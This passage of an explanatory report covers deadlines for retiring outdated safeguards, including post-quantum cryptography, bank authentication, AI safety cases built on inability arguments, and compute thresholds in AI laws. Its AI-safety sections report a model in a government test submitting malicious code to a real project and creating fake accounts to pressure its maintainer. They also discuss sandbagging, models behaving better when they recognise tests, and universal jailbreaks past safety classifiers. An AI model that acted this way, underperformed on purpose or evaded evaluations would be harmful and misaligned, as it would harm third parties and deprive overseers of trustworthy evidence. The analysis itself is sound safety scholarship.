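| Agencies' high-value and high-impact systems | Key establishment (agreeing on a secret key) | 31 December 2030 |
| Agencies' high-value and high-impact systems | Digital signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| Systems of covered federal contractors, under a rule still to be made | NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones | 31 December 2030 |

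Sectigo's *The U.S. government pushes internal PQC migration deadline from 2035 to 2031* overstates the order by describing it as moving the whole deadline four years earlier. The order sets no date for agencies' less important systems.

These dates already look late for some purposes. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal offices had ruled out an "immediate and widespread threat" while calling for a faster transition. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported on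 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

The replacement is ready in that NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, but it may not last as long as its designers hoped. The main standard for key establishment relies on structured lattices, a kind of mathematical grid. In late November, Anthropic wrote that new results from one of its models "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, in *Feds*). It added that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards.

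In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was evaluating for a later post-quantum standard (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The weakness cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process. This took less than three months, but no production system used HAWK, so the designers had no customers to move to another scheme.

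An organisation that may have to replace its encryption again needs systems that let it swap one method for another without rebuilding everything. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any single algorithm. Such agility would have helped Worldpay, whose terminals couldn't change methods at all.

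### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, worked out when an organisation has to start replacing its encryption. The answer depends on how many years its data must stay secret, how many years migration takes, and how many years remain until somebody can break the current encryption.

Until the migration is complete, the organisation goes on encrypting data in the old way. It encrypts the last of this data y years from now, and that data must stay secret for another x years, until x + y years from now. An attacker can record it today and decrypt it after the break. The organisation therefore has a problem if

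x + y > z

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years, needs five years to migrate to new encryption, and expects its current encryption to be broken in 12. The last records encrypted the old way must stay secret for 25 years from now, so they will be readable for 13 years too long. Even an immediate migration would not protect records that an attacker has intercepted in the past eight years, which will still be sensitive when the encryption is broken. The hospital can only limit the damage, by migrating quickly and sending less over networks in the meantime.

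The inequality also explains why the White House put key establishment a year ahead of signatures. A break in 2038 would expose messages from 2028, but nobody could use it to forge a 2028 login. For logins, x is close to zero, and the organisation only has to finish migrating before the break. But some signatures must remain valid for years. If a government signs a passport chip the old way on the last day before it migrates, border officers will have to trust that signature for another ten years.

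The weak point in Mosca's inequality is z, the time until the safeguard is broken, because nobody knows it. Mosca had quantum computers in mind, and their progress is at least partly visible from outside. An AI model can find a mathematical weakness without warning, and whoever discovers it may keep it secret. An organisation has more control over y, the time it takes to replace the safeguard. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA's six steps begin with an inventory, since many organisations don't know where they use encryption. An institution can make that list years before it needs it, and a bank could also list everything that depends on its voice check. For a voice check, x, the time the protected information must stay secure, is zero, but z has already passed, so the bank remains exposed until it replaces the check.

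### Making the laggard pay

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard retired magnetic-stripe payments in shops without forbidding them. A stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate, whereas a chip produces a new cryptographic code each time. European shops and banks had largely moved to chips by the mid-2000s, but American shops didn't want to buy new terminals while few customers had chip cards, and banks didn't want to issue the cards while few shops could read them.

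Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually paid for counterfeit fraud in American shops. From then on, card networks charged the loss to whichever side had not adopted chips. If a thief copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy in a shop without a chip reader, the shop paid. Visa reported that by late 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at shops that had adopted chip readers.

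Such a rule lets each business weigh its own costs. If a hypothetical terminal costs $500 and lasts five years, it pays for itself at a shop that would otherwise lose more than $100 a year to counterfeit cards. A café that loses almost nothing can put off buying one without making anyone else bear the cost.

Petrol stations show the limits of this approach. Replacing a pump's card reader can mean digging up the forecourt, so the networks gave stations until October 2017 to comply, then postponed the deadline twice, to April 2021. The rule also applied only to counterfeit cards used in person, and thieves moved to online shopping, where they need only the card number. Many cards still have the stripe. Mastercard plans to remove it from all of its cards by 2033.

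### Ending codes by text message

Many banks text a one-time code to a customer who logs in or makes a payment, on the assumption that only the customer can read messages sent to that phone number. A thief can get the code by persuading the phone company to move the number to another SIM card. More often, the thief sets up a fake website where the customer types in the code, then enters it on the real one. Temoshok and colleagues therefore don't count any code a person types as resistant to phishing.

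A passkey avoids this. It is a private key stored on the customer's phone or computer, and the device uses it to sign only for the web address where the customer registered it, so the customer has nothing useful to give away on a fake site. The FIDO Alliance, which promotes passkeys, notes that Microsoft, Google and Apple have built them into their products. Banks can also confirm payments in their own apps.

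With replacements available, three bank supervisors have acted, but not in the same way.

- Singapore's central bank and its banking association announced in July 2024 that the major retail banks would stop using one-time passwords for logins within three months. This applied to customers who had activated a digital token in their banking app, so customers without one could still receive codes.
- The central bank of the United Arab Emirates told banks to start phasing out codes sent by text message and email in July 2025 and to finish by the end of March 2026.
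- India's central bank has required banks since 1 April 2026 to check most digital payments with two kinds of evidence, and to compensate customers in full for losses if they break its rules. It encourages alternatives to text messages but does not ban the codes.

India's approach is closest to the card networks' because it relies partly on liability, and change there will probably be slower. Five state banks now offer Visa's payment passkey as a replacement for codes, according to a 2026 report listed by the FIDO Alliance, but most customers can keep using codes. The Emirates' rule is the strictest, and banks there must find another method for every customer who can't use their app.

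### NIST's restricted authenticators

NIST has chosen a middle course, which it calls a restricted authenticator. An authenticator is anything a user presents or controls in order to log in. The status is for methods that are becoming less secure but that some public services still need, and Temoshok and colleagues give it to only one, codes sent over the phone network by text message or voice call. An organisation that uses them must assess and accept the risk, and acknowledge that it will probably grow. It also has to:

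- offer users at least one unrestricted alternative that is secure enough for the same service;
- warn them about the risks and tell them about the alternatives;
- deal with any additional risk to users and services in its risk assessment;
- write a plan for moving to something else if NIST stops accepting the method.

If the organisation finds the risk to anyone unacceptable, it must not use the method. By contrast, NIST banned voice comparison without a transition.

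This is a sensible way to prepare for a retirement. The plan shortens y because the organisation works out how to migrate before it has to, and the alternative protects careful users in the meantime. The warning is probably the weakest part, since people who get codes on their phones rarely read about phone networks. But the restricted status doesn't require retirement. NIST first restricted these codes in 2017 and kept them restricted in 2025, without setting a date or a level of fraud at which it would withdraw approval, so an agency that meets every condition can use them indefinitely.

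### A replacement, a date and someone who can refuse

In the quick retirements, users had something to move to, knew the date well in advance, and could be penalised by somebody outside their organisation if they ignored it. Google could have Chrome turn visitors away from a website, and Visa could charge a shop for fraud committed with a forged card. Neither company needed approval from a court or legislature, and neither had to pay for the new certificates or terminals.

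DES lacked a good replacement for the first three years. The knowledge questions on American government websites had a deadline, but GAO could only recommend that agencies meet it. Voice checks lack two of the three conditions. Few other methods work as easily on any phone, and no third party between a bank and its callers can refuse the checks on the callers' behalf, as a browser can for a website's visitors. A bank supervisor could refuse them for the public, as the Emirates' central bank did with text messages.

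Having all three doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If browser makers had set an earlier SHA-1 deadline, they would have cut off more people with old phones. A replacement can also become outdated before the old safeguard is fully retired. For example, the IRS and Login.gov replaced knowledge questions with codes sent to applicants' phones, a method that NIST has restricted for logins since 2017.

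## Which AI safety cases depend on what models cannot yet do?

Cryptographers make assumptions about how much work an attacker can do, while AI developers often assume that their own models aren't skilled enough to help anyone cause a disaster. They can set out this reasoning in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

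Safety cases come from industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. The developer must presume the system is unsafe and argue otherwise. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the annual chance that a model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The safety case gives arguments that the model meets this objective, evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. Critics say that safety cases create false confidence. There is little research on how well they work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

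An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the model being unable to cause the harm even if it or its user tried. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call this the simplest and best understood kind, and wrote that developers at the time largely relied on it, whether or not they spelled it out.

### From a broad claim to a test score

Goemans and colleagues worked through an inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks this into narrower claims until a test can support each one.

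The developer first lists the ways the model might help with known kinds of attack. Each scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone without technical training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

A developer can't test on a real power grid whether its model would help an untrained attacker, so it uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. If the model scores below an apprentice, the developer concludes that the model can't give an untrained attacker an apprentice's skill. It tests the easiest scenarios first, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

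Assumptions about what models and attackers can't do enter this argument in four places.

| Place | Assumption | Evidence the developer can offer | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's skill | A model that fails the exercises would also fail at a real attack | Expert opinion, and scores of people whose skill is known | The exercises leave out something the model is good at |
| Prompting and tools used in testing | The testers got the best out of the model | Repeated attempts, extra training, independent review | Somebody finds a better technique |
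| What users add later | No later tool or training will lift the model past the limit | Monitoring of what others achieve with similar models | A government trains the model on a secret collection of software flaws |
| Outside defences | Defenders will notice new kinds of attack in time to respond | Threat monitoring and a plan for taking the model offline | The attacks spread faster than the response |

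Goemans and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason a claim might fail despite the evidence, and they list several that have nothing to do with technology. Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on. A developer also has strong incentives to keep a released product on the market, so its plan for taking the product offline may be less reliable than it seems.

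### How the evidence ages

A test result describes one model with one set of tools on one date. After release, users get better tools and learn to write better prompts, so the same model can do more than it did in the test. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore includes a buffer that covers one year of expected improvement from prompting and tools, plus some further training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

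How long a buffer lasts depends on the speed of progress:

t = m / r

where m is the margin between the tested skill and the dangerous level, r is the rate of improvement and t is the time until the margin is gone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 20 points below the dangerous level and that better tools add two points a month. The margin then lasts ten months. If progress doubles in speed, it lasts five. A developer that needs six months to build safeguards would be ready in the first case and late in the second.

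The evidence can also go out of date when something other than the model changes. For example, a biology safety case from early 2023 might have relied on DNA companies to refuse orders for dangerous toxins. It would have become weaker that autumn, when Microsoft's researchers began to find a gap in the companies' screening.

The tests become obsolete too, because a test supports the claim that a model can't do something only while the model fails it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. These results don't prove that the model could help somebody make a weapon, but the tests can no longer support an argument that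 it couldn't.

### What Anthropic could no longer rule out

Anthropic has documented its changing judgements in more detail than most developers. Its policy requires stronger protections for models that reach defined capability thresholds. In early 2025, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below this threshold to need only the ordinary protections, known as level 2.

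That argument failed for the company's next top model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied the level 3 protections as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had crossed it. Anthropic still ruled out the need for level 4. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under level 2.

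Lloyds kept its voice check because it had no evidence of fraud with cloned voices. Anthropic instead treated uncertainty as a reason to add protections, since it lacked evidence that they were unnecessary.

In 2026 the judgements became less clear-cut. The policy Anthropic adopted in February put less weight on whether a model had passed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. In that card, Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. *Section 1* of the summary adds that, because of the model's cyber skills, the company gave it only to partners working on defensive cybersecurity, although its policy did not require this restriction.

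Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's judgement | Main protection |
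|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Well below the weapons threshold | Inability, with ordinary safeguards |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that it needed level 3; ruled out level 4 | Level 3 safeguards |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably past CB-1 | Release to selected partners only |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as past CB-1 but not CB-2 | Expanded biology safeguards |
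| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not past CB-2 | Strong safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.2; vetting for Mythos |

The inability argument therefore still holds, but only for novel weapons. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic based it on four weaknesses: the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, misjudged how reliable its own statements were, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the newer model had not improved on several of these weaknesses. The argument assumes that such weaknesses remain, but a later model could overcome any of them.

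One exercise with Mythos 5.1 suggests that the remaining gap is not large. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to prove much, and defending a crop is a different task from building a weapon. Still, CB-2 is about replacing specialists, and the model nearly did that in this exercise.

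A similar exercise with Mythos 5.2 supported the same conclusion. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the graders' estimate that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

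OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps in the summer of 2025. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could operate a browser, as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each of its critical thresholds as an explicit margin, and it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic and OpenAI instead decided case by case to act before they were sure.

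### Safeguards in place of inability

A developer that can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous skill has to argue that people can't access the skill. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable's strong safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate models that read inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic also monitors use, pays people who report ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy, from theft.

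This argument also assumes that thieves can't steal the weights and that outsiders can't easily find a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets past the safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic reported that finding one took experts significant effort, but that its testers had found a few that might work. Expert effort also protected banks from forged licences until software replaced most of it, and AI may similarly reduce the effort needed to find jailbreaks. Anthropic is better placed than the banks were, because it pays for attacks on its own safeguards and aims to repair a weakness within days or weeks.

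Unlike inability arguments, safeguards can also burden users by blocking legitimate research along with dangerous requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce such false alarms. It still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for both medicine and weapons.

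A safety case that relies on safeguards can therefore go out of date when the developer adjusts them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, from harmless to highly dangerous, that the organisation now gives to models regularly. Most models' scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering 57%. This change helps biologists, but they could not have learned of it from a system card, which describes safeguards at launch. A change for the worse would be missing from the card too.

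In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The company can count only the users it catches.

### What a trial with 153 novices supports

The most direct way to test an inability argument is to give people the model and see what they can do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for a trial in a real laboratory. They randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, without being taught the methods, the participants worked with a harmless virus on tasks that together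 resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, and the difference was not significant.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated afterwards that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting this. Other results hint at a modest benefit. Of the participants with AI models, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as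 likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial therefore shows only that the models of mid-2025 probably did not make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at this kind of laboratory task within eight weeks. At the start, participants could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 models from Google, and GPT-4.5, the GPT-4 series, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The safety classifiers were off, so the result reflects the models' skill, which is what matters for an inability argument.

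The trial doesn't show that the models gave no help, and it didn't measure how much they would help people with training. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. These steps would make a real attempt harder than the trial, but a determined group might have more time and use the models better. 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

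Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Together the two studies suggest that hands-on work was the main obstacle in 2025. A safety case that relied on this obstacle would also have to assume that novices couldn't avoid the hands-on work, for instance by using automated laboratory equipment, which Hong and colleagues did not test.

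The laboratory result appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Two months later, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold for known weapons. A developer can't wait eight months for a trial before deciding whether to release a model, so Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 was reasonable even if the trial suggests the model gave novices little help.

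### If others publish the same skill

Restricting access to one model protects the public only as long as attackers can't get the same skill elsewhere. They can if another developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that these open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, in May or June 2027 attackers will be able to download a model with roughly the cyber skills of Mythos 5.2.

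The developer's safety case might survive once attackers have a similar model, because the developer could argue that its own model no longer adds much to what they already have. But the safeguards would then have little remaining value. A six-month delay is still useful if defenders use the time. That is why it made sense to give Mythos Preview only to defensive partners, who could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. A delay may be less useful in biology, because people can't update their immune systems the way a company updates its software. Epoch AI's estimate also doesn't cover biology.

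Developers of open-weight models have to look further ahead when they first write a safety case. Goemans and colleagues point out that people can copy and share such a model, so its developer can't effectively take it offline if something goes wrong.

### If models recognise tests

Test results are also less informative if models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might hide a skill, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it otherwise would. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical and thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

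The question became more pressing in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It had internet access and its cyber safeguards were switched off for the test, so the incident doesn't show what the public version would do. The institute said no harm resulted.

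In October the institute reported the results of replaying the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, which suggests that it had not attacked because it took the target for part of an exercise. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so they may be better behaved or better at recognising tests.

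A simple formula shows how hard it is to tell the difference:

observed rate = (1 − a) × b

where b is how often the model would misbehave in real use and a is the share of tests that it recognises. The formula assumes that the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Suppose that b is 20%. A model that recognises 80% of tests misbehaves in 4% of them, and one that recognises 95% misbehaves in 1%. Testers would see a fourfold improvement even though the two models are equally dangerous in use. Real models are less tidy than this, and a model that mentions a test may not act on the thought.

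In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which set out the new estimate, acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in Mythos 5.1. But a version trained without the usual safeguards, which the company uses to measure dangerous skills, occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this didn't significantly affect its conclusions, which is plausible because it happened on only a small fraction of tasks.

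### How much the margin covers

Developers answer many of these worries by saying that they set their thresholds early. A developer that acts well before a model becomes dangerous can tolerate some error in its tests and some later improvement by users. Goemans and colleagues rely on the same idea to cover improvements that attackers keep secret. In 2025, Anthropic said it was acting early because it wanted protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them with practice. The level 3 safeguards were in place, as intended, on the day it released Opus 4. Federal agencies retired 1,024-bit RSA keys early for a similar reason.

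NIST could estimate how much computing power it would take to break a 1,024-bit key, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a model is from being able to help with a new weapon. A developer therefore can't calculate how long its margin will last. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described the judgement that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold as much less clear than for earlier models.

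A developer can also move a threshold as its models approach it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Anthropic had published no definition of level 4 when it released Opus 4 under level 3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

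In 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from models that could significantly help people develop them to only those that can replace scarce experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, which weakens the policy, and that Anthropic's system card called the change a clarification. Anthropic reasons that a shortage of experts is the main barrier to new weapons. If that is true, the new wording describes the danger more accurately, but it still leaves less margin than the old one. Outsiders also can't tell how much margin is left because, as Mowshowitz complained in November, it is unclear what test result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold.

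## Which AI laws contain assumptions that go out of date?

A developer can replace an inability argument when its model improves, but lawmakers have to write rules for models that nobody has built yet. Several AI laws therefore use a compute threshold, which means they apply to models trained with more than a set number of operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). The number is a proxy for danger, as resemblance to a known toxin is in DNA screening. The capability assumption is that a model trained with fewer operations can't do anything dangerous enough to need the law.

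### Why lawmakers count operations

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For every token, each parameter takes about two operations to make a prediction and four to correct the model afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

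A developer decides on both numbers before training starts, because it has to reserve the machines. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the European Commission as saying that training a large model "takes considerable planning". EU law can therefore require developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting to pass the threshold. A capability test needs a finished model, and by then the developer has spent the money and may already be using the model internally.

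Compute also tracked capability fairly well when lawmakers chose it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Estimated capability rose roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount of capability, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the central estimate. But this relationship holds only while training methods stay the same, and they keep changing.

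### Three laws and two numbers

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | In force for these models; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state legislature |

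The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). This puts the model in the Act's strictest category for general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk. The developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's power to fine starts in August 2026.

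The Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. This doesn't take a new law, but *Article 97* gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The threshold in the official text is still 10^25. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Those criteria may deserve the higher priority, since they would let the Commission catch dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

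The EU has also struggled to finish other technical parts of the Act on time. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the bodies writing standards for high-risk AI systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules that depended on those standards.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden used the same threshold in an executive order in October 2023, when no known model had reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under SB 53, a company that trains such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if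 it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but it can only advise, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. Committee amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have given a state agency the power to update the definition from 2027, according to the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because it would have covered only the largest and most expensive models. The bill he signed a year later also uses size to determine what it covers, though it requires much less of developers.

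New York copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the law and add reporting requirements. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute, and the department can only recommend changes to it, in a yearly report that starts in 2028.

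### What a sixfold gain does to a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. To measure how fast, Ho and colleagues used the equation

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's estimated capability, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a method. This gave an average k of 0.168. They then calculated b for the most capable models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

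exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The number of operations needed will drop below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because k is. The table shows the central estimate and the results for two of the three families.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
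|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (LLaMA 2) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6 (average of the families) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20 (LLaMA 3.1) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, and their full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. They also had to assume that progress is equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to test it. Still, even the slower rate in the table is fast compared with the pace of legislation. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If the central estimate has held since then, a capability that needed 10^26 operations on that day now needs about 1.2 × 10^25.

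Direct evidence now shows that 10^26 operations no longer marks the frontier. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. California and New York also count this training.

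### Who would still be covered

The state laws probably still cover Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Both states define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so one model of that size is enough to qualify.

But SB 53's requirements for a risk plan, release reports and safety incident reports apply only to a frontier developer's frontier models. The law encourages reports of incidents with smaller models but doesn't require them. Its whistleblower protections are broader, because they cover catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. An Anthropic employee who reported such a risk from a small Claude model would have this protection, but an employee of a company that had never used more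 than 10^26 operations to train a model would not.

The practical effect on Anthropic is small for now, since it publishes system cards for its smaller models anyway. The gap matters more for a developer that never trains a model above 10^26 operations. On the central estimate, in a year that developer could use 1.7 × 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today, which would keep it outside both state laws but above the EU's threshold. A year later it would be below the EU's threshold too, and the Commission would have to find the model and designate it. California's legislators anticipated this and wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need more legislation.

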